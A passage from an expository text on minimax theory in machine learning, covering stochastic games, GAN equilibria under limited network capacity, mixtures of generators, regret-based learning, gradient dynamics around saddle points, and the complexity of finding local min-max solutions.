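5. In each state, let both players use optimal mixed strategies for the final table. If play stopped after t steps and the players received the final guess for the state they had reached, these strategies would guarantee the value of the starting state. Everything after step t has a weight of at most $\gamma^t$ times a constant, so the same holds for the endless game.

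The optimal strategies are *stationary*, meaning they depend only on the current state. They remain optimal against an opponent who uses the whole history of play.

An example by T. E. S. Raghavan has one state that matters. Each player picks option 1 or 2. If both pick 1, the maximiser gets 3 and the game stays in that state. If both pick 2, the maximiser gets 1 and the game also stays. If they differ, the maximiser gets 0 and the game moves to a state where nobody gains anything again. With γ = 1/2, the table for the first state is

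$$\begin{pmatrix}3+\tfrac12v&0\\0&1+\tfrac12v\end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from v = 0, the updates give 0.75, 0.977 and 1.043 and converge to about 1.070. At that value, both players pick option 1 with probability about 0.30.

The payoff of this game is not convex-concave in the two policies. If the minimiser always picks option 1 and the maximiser picks it with probability q, the payoff is 3q/(1 − q/2), which is convex in q rather than concave, as the maximiser's side requires. Sion's theorem still applies, because with one state the payoff is a ratio of two linear functions of each player's probability, which is both quasi-convex and quasi-concave. With more states, products like xy reappear and this argument fails, but Shapley's proof still works. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the minimax equation for games with a fixed number of steps and notes that it differs from the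 theorem for tables because the payoff is not linear in each player's policy.

Without discounting or a chance of stopping, the update is no longer guaranteed to shrink differences. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* reports results for the long-run average payoff under conditions that keep movement between states well mixed. Shapley's proof also assumes that each player can choose probabilities separately in each state. A neural policy uses the same weights for all states, so an update that improves its play in one state can worsen it in another, and solving the game state by state may require a policy that the network cannot represent.

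## Neural networks of limited capacity

A single policy network may be unable to represent the strategy a game requires, and the same problem arises for the two networks in a GAN. Training chooses a distribution or a scoring function indirectly, by setting a network's *parameters*, which are its numerical weights. Each setting of the weights gives one distribution of outputs or one scoring function. The payoff V is convex-concave in distributions and scoring functions, but it is generally neither convex in the generator's weights nor concave in the discriminator's.

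Sion's theorem can fail to apply even when the discriminator has only two weights. Consider a discriminator that multiplies its input by a and then by b. With weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1), it returns the input unchanged, while with (0, 0), halfway between them, it always returns 0. Suppose the payoff V is 1 when the discriminator returns its input and 0 when it always returns 0. V is then lower at the midpoint than at either of the other two settings, so it is not quasi-concave in the weights, as the theorem requires. Larger networks have many such pairs of equivalent settings, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

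Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, name two obstacles to using Sion's theorem for GANs: the weights can be arbitrarily large, and the problem is not convex. Bounding the weights or using Fan's theorem would remove the first obstacle, but a change of variables does not remove the second. If the players choose functions and distributions instead of weights, V is convex-concave, but the set of available functions may not be convex, because the average of two networks' scoring functions may be a function that no network of that size can produce. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also concludes that neural GANs do not meet the classical conditions for swapping min and max. The minimax and maximin values could still be equal without those conditions, but in some very small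 games they are not.

### A generator that can produce only one output

Suppose half of the data are A and half are B. The generator has two settings: always produce A, or always produce B. The discriminator scores A as t and B as −t, where t is any number from −1 to 1. Let V be the mean score of the data minus the mean score of the generator's outputs. The data's mean score is always 0, so V is −t if the generator produces A and t if it produces B.

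If the generator commits first, the discriminator gives the missing output the high score, so V is 1, which is the min-max value. If the discriminator commits first, the generator produces whichever output scores higher, so V is −|t|. The discriminator maximizes this by choosing t = 0, so the max-min value is 0.

A generator that produces A with probability p gives the payoff (1 − 2p)t. At p = 1/2 this is 0 for every t, so the min-max value falls to 0 and the gap closes. The discriminator does not need to mix, because its choices of t form an interval and V is linear in t.

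In an example from *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017), both players have to mix for the min-max and max-min values to be equal. The data are three equally spaced points on a circle, and the generator always produces one point of its choice. The discriminator's score is a narrow bump, equal to 1 at a centre of its choice and almost 0 a third of the way round. With V defined as before, the min-max value is about 1/3, because when the generator commits first, the discriminator can put its bump on a data point far from the generator's point. The max-min value is about −2/3, because when the discriminator commits first, the generator can put its point under the bump. If the generator mixes evenly over the three data points, the min-max value falls to 0, but the max-min value stays at about −2/3. It rises to 0 only if the discriminator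 also places its bump at random on one of the three data points.

### GANs without a Nash equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that standard GAN objectives can have the same defect. In their setting, the data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ > 1 in every direction. The generator multiplies normally distributed noise by a matrix W and adds a shift u, and W may not stretch the noise by more than a factor of 1 in any direction. The generator can therefore produce the right shape but not enough spread, and the setting is not realizable. Three games of this kind have no Nash equilibrium:

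- The 2014 GAN, and every other f-divergence GAN that Nowozin and colleagues listed, with an unrestricted discriminator and noise of the same dimension as the data.
- The second-order Wasserstein GAN, or W2GAN, which charges for moving probability by the square of the distance. With quadratic discriminators it does not even have a local equilibrium, in which neither player gains by a small change.
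- The ordinary Wasserstein GAN, when data and noise are single numbers.

In the third game, suppose the data have standard deviation 2 and the generator's standard deviation can be at most 1. The generator closest to the data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Real examples tend to lie further from 0 than generated ones, so the best discriminator is D(x) = |x|, and the payoff is about 0.798. Against this discriminator, the generator gains by moving its outputs away from 0 in either direction.

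| Generator (standard deviation 1) | Payoff against the frozen discriminator | Payoff against a new best discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Mean 1 | 0.429 | 1.167 |
| Mean 3 | −1.405 | 3.001 |

This proves there is no saddle point. The generator in a saddle point must attain the outer minimum, and only the generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 does. The best discriminator against it is |x|, up to an added constant, and the generator can then lower the payoff by shifting its mean.

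The two values also differ, since the min-max value is 0.798 and the max-min value is 0. A constant discriminator guarantees a payoff of 0, and no discriminator that commits first can guarantee more. If the generator draws its shift from a normal distribution with variance 3, its outputs have variance 1 + 3 = 4, the same as the data, and the average payoff is 0 against every discriminator. At least one shift must therefore give a payoff of 0 or less against any given discriminator. Allowing the generator to mix over shifts makes the two values equal.

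In the conference version of the work, *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020), the theorem also limits the length of the shift u, and the game still has no equilibrium. This limit makes the generator's parameter set compact, so the missing equilibrium must come from the lack of convexity rather than from an unbounded parameter set.

The game may still have an equilibrium when the generator cannot match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar reverse the mismatch, so that σ is below 1 and W must stretch the noise by a factor of at least 1 in every direction. In both Wasserstein games, the generator closest to the data is then part of a Nash equilibrium. In one dimension, the best discriminator against a generator that is too wide is −|x|, which gives higher scores to outputs near the centre. The closest generator is already centred and as narrow as the rule allows, so it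 cannot improve its score against this discriminator.

These theorems concern linear generators. For deep networks, the evidence comes from experiments. In six of these experiments, Farnia and Ozdaglar froze a trained discriminator, and the generator continued to lower the payoff. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) examined whether existing training methods find local Nash equilibria. Farnia and Ozdaglar summarise its findings as showing that they mostly do not, and that leading designs typically settle at stationary points that are not equilibria.

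Some recent work still treats Nash equilibrium as the practical target of training. *UCD* (2025), which concerns GANs that generate pictures of a requested class, estimates closeness to equilibrium from the discriminator's accuracy when it is reused for classification. High accuracy may be a sign of a good discriminator, but it does not measure how much either player could gain by changing its strategy, as a duality gap would.

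### Proximal equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker kind of equilibrium that takes account of the order of play. The generator still compares its options against a given discriminator D, but the discriminator may adjust before the comparison, at a price. The new payoff is

$$V^{\text{prox}}_\lambda(G,D)=\max_{D'}\Bigl[V(G,D')-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|D'-D\|^2\Bigr].$$

The last term penalizes the discriminator for moving from D to D′, with weight λ. A *proximal equilibrium* is a saddle point of this new payoff. As λ goes to infinity, the discriminator can no longer adjust, and the definition becomes that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and the definition requires only that the generator solve the min-max problem and the discriminator be a best response to that generator. Any proximal equilibrium for one λ is also one for every smaller λ.

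Farnia and Ozdaglar measure the size of an adjustment by how much the slope of the scoring function changes, averaged over the data. They prove that in the W2GAN, the generator closest to the data forms a proximal equilibrium with its best discriminator if the best discriminators against all available generators form a convex set. They prove a similar result for the ordinary Wasserstein GAN under stronger assumptions.

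The one-dimensional normal game meets the condition for the W2GAN. Let the transport cost be half the squared distance and set λ = 1. If the generator shifts by u, a discriminator that follows the shift gains u²/2 but incurs a penalty of u²/2 for the adjustment. These cancel, so the generator gains nothing by shifting. In the game with outputs A and B, by contrast, the only best discriminators are t = −1 and t = 1. This set is not convex, and the game has no proximal equilibrium for any λ above 0.

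A proximal equilibrium describes a solution of the min-max problem, in which the generator moves first, and how freely the discriminator must be able to respond so that the generator has no incentive to deviate. Its existence does not make the min-max and max-min values of the original game equal.

Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the six frozen-discriminator runs with the proximal payoff and λ = 0.1. In five of the six, neither the payoff nor the picture quality changed much. In the sixth, a Wasserstein GAN trained on celebrity faces, the payoff still fell, but only about a third as far as before. They also trained GANs on the proximal payoff from the start, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The table gives *Inception scores*, which are higher when a standard image classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across pictures.

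| GAN and network size | Ordinary training | Proximal training |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, smaller | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Wasserstein, larger | 2.52 | 4.23 |
| Spectrally normalised, smaller | 5.12 | 5.72 |
| Spectrally normalised, larger | 5.62 | 6.12 |

Proximal training did better each time. But it also used 20 discriminator steps per generator step, compared with 5 in ordinary training, so some of the gain may come from a better-trained discriminator.

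### Mixtures of networks

By Glicksberg's theorem, min and max can be swapped when both players use mixed strategies, randomising over whole networks, provided that both parameter sets are compact and V is continuous in the weights. Hsieh, Liu and Cevher show in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* that essentially all existing GAN objectives can be written in this mixed form.

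It is easy to claim too much from this theorem. In *DUEL* (2026), a method that trains a Challenger and a Solver against each other on reasoning about images, the researchers use it correctly to show that a mixed equilibrium exists. They then write

$$\max_\theta\min_\phi V(\theta,\phi)=\min_\phi\max_\theta V(\theta,\phi),$$

where θ and φ are single settings of the two models' weights. The theorem gives this equality only for distributions over θ and φ. The game with outputs A and B is a counterexample to the stronger statement, because its choices form compact sets and its payoff is continuous, yet its values in single choices are 1 and 0.

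An optimal mixture might involve infinitely many networks. Arora and colleagues proved that a finite number is nearly as good. They write the GAN payoff as

$$V(G,D)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[h(D(x))]+\mathbb E_{x\sim p_g}[h(1-D(x))],$$

where h is a concave function. Taking h(y) = y gives the Wasserstein payoff, and h(y) = log y gives the 2014 payoff. The proof needs h to be bounded, so the logarithm has to be replaced by log(δ + (1 − δ)y) for some small δ, as is common in practice.

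Suppose that each network has p parameters in a bounded set, that h lies between −Δ and Δ, and that the generators include some that produce almost exactly any given output. Then there is a list of

$$T=\frac{C\,\Delta^2\,p\,\log(LL'L_h\,p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

generators such that choosing evenly among them holds every discriminator to within ε of the game's value. C is a constant. L, L′ and $L_h$ limit how fast a network's output can change with its weights, how fast it can change with its inputs, and how fast h can change. The proof has four steps:

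1. The value of the game is 2h(1/2). A discriminator that always answers 1/2 guarantees it. A mixed generator can come as close to it as one likes by drawing a real example and then using a network that produces almost exactly that example.
2. Draw T generators at random from an optimal mixture. Against any one discriminator, the average payoff of the T generators is very likely to be close to that of the full mixture. The chance of a large error shrinks exponentially with T.
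3. There are infinitely many discriminators, so choose a finite grid of weight settings that comes close to all of them. The number of grid points is exponential in p, but the chance of a large error at any one of them is exponentially small in T. If T is somewhat larger than p/ε², the chance of a large error anywhere on the grid is below 1.
4. Some draw of T generators therefore works against the whole grid. Every other discriminator has nearly the same weights as one on the grid, so its payoff is nearly the same too.

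Because of the exponential decay in step 2, the number of generators needed grows slowly with the number of discriminators. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and ε is 0.1, 2,764 generators are enough for one million possible discriminators, and 4,145 are enough for a billion. The number of generators becomes large only because the number of distinguishable neural networks is exponential in p.

The discriminator needs no mixture, because always answering 1/2 is already optimal.

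### Experiments with small mixtures

Arora and colleagues built a training method called MIX+GAN on this idea. It trains several generators and several discriminators with the same design but separate weights. The payoff is the average over all pairs, and the method also learns the probability of using each network. To produce a picture, it first picks a generator according to these probabilities. Some networks tended to stop being used during training, so the researchers added a term that keeps the probabilities from becoming too uneven.

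Memory limited the mixtures to about five networks a side. On CIFAR-10 the Inception scores were as follows.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN | 7.16 |
| DCGAN with five times as many parameters | 7.34 |
| Mixture of five DCGANs | 7.72 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 3.82 |
| Mixture of five Wasserstein GANs | 4.04 |
| Real photographs | 11.24 |

The most informative comparison is with the larger DCGAN, which has about as many parameters as the mixture. Arora and colleagues tried 27 combinations of training settings for it, and it still did worse than the mixture, so the gain for DCGAN does not come from size alone. However, the best single GAN in their comparison, which has a different design, scored 8.59, and their mixtures of that design did worse.

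Five networks are also far fewer than the theorem requires. The experiment supports mixing as a way to get better pictures, but it does not show that the trained mixtures were close to equilibrium, and the researchers did not measure how much either side could still gain.

### Folding a mixture into one network

Arora and colleagues turn their mixture into a single network that uses part of its random noise to select one of the T generators. The network runs all T generators on the same noise. An extra noise variable falls into one of T equally likely intervals, one for each generator, and the network adds a large negative number to the last layer of every generator except the selected one. The last layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so only the selected generator contributes to the sum. The combined network has one more layer than the original generators and about p²/ε² parameters,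 ignoring constants and logarithms.

This network and the discriminator that always outputs 1/2 form an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies. But the generator has about p²/ε² parameters, while the equilibrium holds only against the original discriminators, which have p. If the discriminators grow, the generator has to grow again.

Gidel and colleagues prove a more general result, for networks of a common design and for games other than GANs. They start from the *convex hull* of each player's choices, which is the set of all averages of its scoring functions or all mixtures of its distributions. If the players choose from these hulls and the original sets are compact, Sion's theorem gives the game a value. A sampling argument like the one above shows that a limited number of small networks comes within ε of that value. The remaining step is to fit those small networks into one larger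 network.

For scoring functions this is exact. Placing K networks side by side and dividing their last layers by K gives one wider network whose output is their average. For generators the larger network divides up its noise. Suppose that the noise z is a single number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. To mix $g_1$ and $g_2$ evenly, set

$$g(z)=\begin{cases}g_1(2z) & \text{if } z<\tfrac12,\\ g_2(2z-1) & \text{if } z\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

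Half of the noise values now produce the full range of $g_1$'s outputs, and the other half produce the full range of $g_2$'s. A network's output cannot jump at z = 1/2, so it has to change steeply over a narrow interval. Noise values in that interval produce a few outputs that belong to neither generator. Larger weights allow a steeper change and therefore fewer such outputs.

The theorem says that there is a generator g\* and a discriminator d\*, each with p parameters, such that

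$$\max_{d\ \text{small}}V(g^*,d)-\min_{g\ \text{small}}V(g,d^*)\le\varepsilon+\text{a term that shrinks as the weights may grow.}$$

The left side resembles the duality gap of the pair, except that the opponents are restricted to small networks. "Approximate" therefore means both that each player may still gain up to roughly ε and that the guarantee covers only opponents much smaller than the players themselves. Another discriminator as large as d\* might do far better against g\*.

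The proof also makes several assumptions about the game:

- V is linear in each player's function or distribution. The Wasserstein payoff meets this condition, but the 2014 payoff is curved in D and does not.
- The weights are bounded, and the payoff does not change too fast with them.
- Generators use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and their noise is a single number. Practical generators usually take many noise variables. Gidel and colleagues think an extension to more than one is possible but very challenging.

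Gidel and colleagues tested a game outside these limits, Colonel Blotto, using 16 noise variables. In this game, two players divide equal armies over several battlefields, and the larger force wins each field. The researchers used three fields and a smoothed payoff, and trained one small network for each player. Across 40 runs, the amount that a best response could win from the trained player fell during training. The player also learned to avoid two weak strategies: splitting its army evenly and putting everything on one field. This suggests that a single pair of networks can come close to equilibrium in a small game, even where the theorem does not apply.

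### How large the networks must be

The guarantees require enormous networks. In the theorem of Gidel and colleagues, the small opponents have about

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2M}\sqrt{\frac{p}{\ln(4L\sqrt p/\varepsilon)}}-6$$

parameters, where M bounds the payoff and L limits how fast it changes with the weights. For players with a billion parameters, ε = 0.1 and M = L = 1, this is only about 400. The opponents' weights must also be smaller than the players' by the ratio of the two sizes, which here is a factor of more than two million.

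Withstanding discriminators with q parameters takes a mixture of roughly q/ε² generators with q parameters each, so the total number of parameters grows with q²/ε², as does the bound of Arora and colleagues. For a fixed ε, the size of the discriminators that the mixture can withstand therefore grows with the square root of its own size. For discriminators with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, with all constants set to 1, their formula gives 1.6 billion generators and a combined network of about 1.6 quadrillion parameters.

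These figures are upper limits on what is needed, since the proofs allow for the worst case. Real data and networks have structure that the proofs ignore, and much smaller networks may have approximate equilibria. But the theorems cannot explain why GANs of ordinary size work as well as they do.

A more recent result covers opponents of the same size but requires wide networks. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) study two-layer networks whose outputs enter a payoff that is strongly convex for one player and strongly concave for the other. They prove that if the networks are wide enough, alternating gradient steps from a random start are very likely to reach a pair with a duality gap of at most ε. Small changes to the weights of a very wide network can move its outputs on the training examples in any direction, so gradient steps on the weights can exploit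 the payoff's convexity and concavity in the outputs.

The width must grow in proportion to the cube of the number of training examples divided by the input dimension. For MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, this is about 275 billion hidden units if all other factors are 1. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that for ordinary training with a single loss, the width need only grow in proportion to the number of examples.

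Their result does not directly apply to GANs. Both networks in their payoff receive fixed training examples, whereas a GAN's discriminator receives the generator's outputs, which change during training. The plain Wasserstein payoff also lacks the strong curvature the proof requires, so one would have to add a penalty for each player.

### What a limited discriminator misses

Even an exact saddle point can be a poor result if the discriminator is too simple. In the game with two outputs, let A be the number 1 and B the number −1, and let the discriminator score any number x as tx. Suppose the generator picks one number g between −1 and 1 and always produces it. The payoff is −tg, and g = 0 with t = 0 is a saddle point, so the min-max and max-min values are equal without mixing. Yet the generator always produces 0, which never occurs in the data. The discriminator cannot detect this because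 it compares only averages, and the generator's average matches that of the data.

Neural discriminators are far more capable, but a version of the problem remains. Arora and colleagues define the *neural net distance* between two distributions as the greatest advantage that any discriminator in a given class of networks can gain in telling them apart. They prove that if the networks have p parameters, a random sample of about

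$$\frac{\Delta^2\,p\,\log(LL_h\,p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples is very likely to be within ε of the full distribution by this measure. A generator could therefore store that many pictures, replay them at random and come within ε of the ideal payoff against every discriminator in the class. Giving the discriminator more training examples does not help, because its own size is the limit.

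This formula has the same form as the one for the number of generators in a mixture, and for the same reason. The mixture in that proof can consist of networks that each produce almost exactly one picture. The approximate equilibrium that the theorem guarantees may therefore be a generator that produces only a long list of memorised pictures. Arora and colleagues conclude that current GAN objectives cannot enforce diversity, and cite a follow-up study by Arora and Zhang that found this lack of diversity in practice.

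How much this matters depends on the purpose. With a million parameters, ε = 0.1 and the constants set to 1, the list could have 1.6 billion pictures, which may be enough for some uses. Arora and colleagues remark that if human vision is also a network of moderate size, pictures can look realistic to people even though the generator has not learned the true distribution. Gidel and colleagues treat limited capacity as part of what training should aim for. The best strategy in the video game StarCraft II differs between players who can make 10 moves a second and players who can make 100, so an agent meant to compete with people should train against opponents with human limits.

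Removing the limit on the discriminator makes comparisons based on finite samples unreliable. Arora and colleagues consider two samples from the same normal distribution in a high dimension, scaled so that two random points are usually about 1.4 apart. Unless the samples are exponentially large, the Wasserstein distance between them is at least 1.1, although the true distance is 0. A perfect generator would therefore look almost as bad as one that had learned nothing. If the discriminators are instead networks with p parameters, the payoff on a sample of the size given by the formula above is close to the true payoff for all of them at once. Limiting the discriminator therefore lets training generalise from a sample, but it also hides a lack of diversity in the generator's output.

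One compromise is to let the discriminator grow with the accuracy required. *Learning Brenier Potentials with Convex Generative Adversarial Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that, for every ε, there is a class of ReLU discriminators that contains, for each available generator, a discriminator that performs within ε of the best possible one. The min-max problem over these networks is then within ε of the ideal problem, so a generator that solves it is close to optimal for the ideal problem too. This gives the min-max value a clear meaning even if it doesn't equal the max-min value. But as ε shrinks, the discriminators gain parameters, and the number of training examples required by the bound of Arora and colleagues increases.

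## Whether training reaches the saddle point

A game can have a saddle point that training never reaches. In games with finitely many pure strategies, repeated play reaches one if the players average their strategies over all rounds. Such averaging is rarely practical for neural networks, and the point where their training settles is often not a saddle point.

### Regret and repeated play

Suppose a generator and a discriminator play the same zero-sum game for T rounds. In round t the generator uses the mixed strategy $p_t$ and the discriminator uses $q_t$. The generator's *regret* $R_g$ is the total payoff minus the lowest total that any single strategy would have achieved against the same opponents. The discriminator's regret $R_d$ has the signs reversed:

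$$R_g=\sum_t V(p_t,q_t)-\min_p\sum_t V(p,q_t),\qquad R_d=\max_q\sum_t V(p_t,q)-\sum_t V(p_t,q_t).$$

Regret measures a player against one fixed strategy because no player could match the best sequence of strategies. In an example from the lecture by Daskalakis and colleagues, a learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 each round, and a fair coin flip then sets the loss to x or 1 − x. Every learner loses 1/2 per round on average, while someone who knew the flips in advance would lose nothing.

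Playing whatever has worked best so far does not guarantee low regret. In another example from the lecture, the learner picks x between −1 and 1. The loss is x/2 in the first round and then alternates between −x and x. The best choice in hindsight alternates between −1 and 1 and is always the worst choice for the next round, so the learner loses 1 per round, while always playing 0 would lose nothing. Adding a quadratic penalty on x solves the problem, because over T rounds the learner then moves only between −1/√T and 1/√T. When T is 10,000, it loses about 0.01 per round.

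Adding the two regrets cancels the payoffs that the players actually received. Write $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ for the players' average strategies. In a finite game V is linear in each player's probabilities, so

$$\frac{R_g+R_d}{T}=\max_q V(\bar p,q)-\min_p V(p,\bar q).$$

The right side is the duality gap of the average strategies, so if both players' average regret approaches zero, the average strategies approach a saddle point. This also holds when V is convex-concave but not linear, because the duality gap is then at most the left side.

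Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, gave a simple method with low regret. The generator keeps a positive number for each of its n pure strategies and plays each strategy with probability proportional to its number. After each round it multiplies each number by $\beta^{v}$, where v is the payoff that strategy would have produced and β is slightly below 1. Strategies with high payoffs, which are bad for the generator, therefore become less likely. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and β is chosen to suit T, the average regret is at most

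$$\Delta_T=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}}+\frac{\ln n}{T}.$$

With two pure strategies, this is about 0.125 after 100 rounds and 0.012 after 10,000. With a million strategies, it is only 0.054 after 10,000 rounds, because it depends on the number of strategies only through the logarithm.

The minimax theorem for finite games follows in four steps:

1. Let the generator use this method, and let the discriminator play a best response to $p_t$ in every round.
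2. The discriminator's regret is then at most zero, since no fixed strategy can do better than a best response in each round.
3. The generator's average regret is at most $\Delta_T$, so the duality gap of the average strategies is also at most $\Delta_T$.
4. The minimax gap is never larger than the duality gap of any pair. It is therefore at most $\Delta_T$ for every T, and since $\Delta_T$ approaches zero, the minimax gap is zero.

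In the coin game with T = 100, β is about 0.895. The producer starts by showing heads with probability 1/2, and the judge guesses heads. The producer's probability of heads then falls to 0.472, the judge guesses tails, and the probability returns to 1/2. This two-round cycle repeats until the end. The producer's average probability of heads is 0.486 and the judge's is 1/2, so the duality gap of the averages is about 0.014, well below the guaranteed 0.125. The judge's choice never settles, because it keeps switching between two pure strategies.

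### Averaging strategies and averaging weights

In a finite game, players can average their strategies by averaging lists of probabilities. Averaging the weights of two networks is different, because two settings that compute the same function can average to one that computes a quite different function, as the two-weight discriminator in the previous section showed. Averaging weights is safe if the payoff is convex-concave in them, but for networks it generally is not.

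Averaging the strategies themselves requires saving the networks from every round and picking among them at random. This quickly takes up a lot of storage, and most users want a single network at the end.

Freund and Schapire's method also cannot run directly on the set of all networks, because in each round it would have to update a separate number for every possible setting of the weights. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings. The required number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of this count, so it is about 2.4 trillion for an average regret of 0.1.

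### Gradient steps around a saddle point

Training by gradient steps avoids this bookkeeping, but it can fail even in the game V = xy, where the generator chooses x and the discriminator chooses y. If both take a step of size 0.1 at the same time, the update is

$$x\leftarrow x-0.1y,\qquad y\leftarrow y+0.1x.$$

The new squared distance from the saddle point (0, 0) is

$$(x-0.1y)^2+(y+0.1x)^2=1.01\,(x^2+y^2).$$

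The distance grows by a factor of √1.01, about 1.005, at every step. After 100 steps it is 1.64 times as large. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but does not reverse it.

The *extragradient* method, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step first. It computes the gradients at the trial point, returns to the starting point and moves from there using the new gradients. On V = xy the update becomes

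$$x\leftarrow 0.99x-0.1y,\qquad y\leftarrow 0.99y+0.1x.$$

The squared distance is now multiplied by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 at each step, so after 100 steps the distance is about 0.61 of what it was. The path spirals inward instead of outward because each player responds to where the opponent is about to be.

This method needs two gradient computations per step. *Optimistic mirror descent*, which Daskalakis and colleagues recommend in the lecture, needs only one. It takes a step of twice the usual size along the current gradient, then undoes one ordinary step along the previous gradient. The following table shows distances from the saddle point when training starts at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1.

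| Method | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1.64 |
| Alternating gradient steps | between 0.98 and 1.03 throughout |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic mirror descent | 0.61 |
| Average of the first 100 simultaneous points | 0.26 |

Alternating steps, in which the discriminator responds to the generator's new choice, leave x² + y² − 0.1xy unchanged, so the pair stays on a fixed ellipse around the saddle point. They therefore do not produce the outward spiral that the lecture attributes to them.

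The last row illustrates the regret argument. If the step size is 1/√T, the final point of the simultaneous method is about 1.65 times as far from the saddle point as the starting point, however large T is. The average of all the points still approaches the saddle point as T grows, and is within 0.027 of it for T = 10,000. If the step size does not shrink as T grows, the points spiral outward so fast that their average eventually moves away too.

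Some GANs contain this game. In an example from the lecture, the data are normally distributed around the point (3, 4), the generator shifts normal noise by θ, and the discriminator scores a point x as w·x. The Wasserstein payoff is then w·((3, 4) − θ), which is the game V = xy in each coordinate, apart from a shift and a sign. Gradient descent circled around θ = (3, 4), while optimistic mirror descent converged to it. When a Wasserstein GAN was trained with the optimistic method on CIFAR-10 photographs, its pictures had Inception scores about as good as those from other popular methods, so the method did not clearly improve picture quality.

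Adding 0.1x² − 0.1y² to V = xy also stops the cycling, because the added curvature makes the payoff strictly convex in x and strictly concave in y. After 100 simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, the distance to the saddle point falls to about 0.22 times its starting value.

Flokas and colleagues extended this idea to some payoffs that are not convex-concave in the weights. In their games, each player's weights pass through nonlinear functions, and the payoff is convex-concave in the outputs of those functions. If this inner payoff is strictly convex for one player or strictly concave for the other, gradient descent-ascent in the limit of tiny steps converges to its saddle point. Without strictness it may circle forever, but adding a small penalty makes it converge to a slightly shifted solution. The proof requires each output of the nonlinear functions to have its own weights, whereas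 the outputs of ordinary networks share weights. It also excludes starting points from which gradient steps get stuck before reaching the solution. The convergence proof of Cai and colleagues for imitation learning similarly relies on a strongly convex penalty.

### Local minimax points

If V is not convex-concave, it may have no saddle point for training to approach, and not even a local Nash equilibrium. The smooth function V = sin(x + y) has neither. Wherever both of its partial derivatives are zero, V is at a maximum in both players' variables or a minimum in both, but an equilibrium needs a minimum in the generator's variable and a maximum in the discriminator's.

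Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that local Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for GANs, because its definition ignores the order of play. They define a *local minimax point* by two conditions:

- With the generator fixed, the discriminator is at a local maximum of V.
- The generator is at a local minimum of the payoff that results after the discriminator has made its best small adjustment. This must hold for every sufficiently small limit on that adjustment.

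Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the converse is false. For sin(x + y), every point with x + y = π/2 is a local minimax point. The payoff there is 1, and if the generator moves slightly, the discriminator can restore it by moving the same distance the other way.

Jin and colleagues' example V = −x² + 5xy − y² shows the difference more clearly. At (0, 0) with y held fixed, the payoff is −x², which is highest at x = 0, so the generator could gain by moving in either direction. But if the discriminator then makes its best response, y = 2.5x, the payoff becomes 5.25x². The generator therefore loses by moving, and (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

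Whether gradient training reaches this point depends on which player learns faster. If both players take very small steps and the discriminator's step is γ times the generator's, the pair spirals into (0, 0) for γ above 1, spirals away for γ below 1, and circles for γ = 1. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as γ goes to infinity, the points that attract gradient descent-ascent are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases in which V has no curvature in some direction of y. This gives a theoretical reason to train the discriminator faster than the generator, as many GAN recipes do. But for any fixed γ, there are payoffs for which gradient steps settle at a point that is optimal in neither order of play.

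A local solution to the min-max problem may not be a global one. On closed and bounded sets, a continuous V always has a *global minimax point*, at which the generator attains the outer minimum and the discriminator responds optimally. But gradient methods may be unable to stop there. For example, let V = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. The generator's best choice is x = 0, and the discriminator's best responses to it are π and −π. At y = π, the generator's gradient pushes x below 0. The discriminator's best response is then near −π, where the generator's gradient would push x back up, but small steps cannot jump there from π. Jin and colleagues also show that some smooth payoffs on compact sets have no local minimax point at all.

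Convergence is easier to guarantee if the discriminator can be re-optimised almost fully after each generator step. Jin and colleagues prove that the generator then approaches a point where a smoothed version of the worst-case payoff is nearly flat, up to an error that depends on how well the discriminator maximises. Such a point may still be a poor local solution.

### How hard it is to find a local solution

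No method can avoid these difficulties for every smooth payoff. Computer scientists have studied the modest goal of finding an *approximate stationary point*, where neither player can improve by more than ε within the allowed set, as estimated from the gradient. Such a point need not be a saddle point or even a local minimax point.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that an approximate local solution of this kind always exists if ε is large enough relative to the size of the allowed moves, but that finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may take very long to find. A typical problem in the class gives one end of a path through an enormous graph and asks for another end. Following the path leads to an answer, but the path may be exponentially long. Finding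 a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is also in PPAD, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. Deciding whether an approximate global saddle point exists is harder still, and Daskalakis et al. showed that it is NP-hard.

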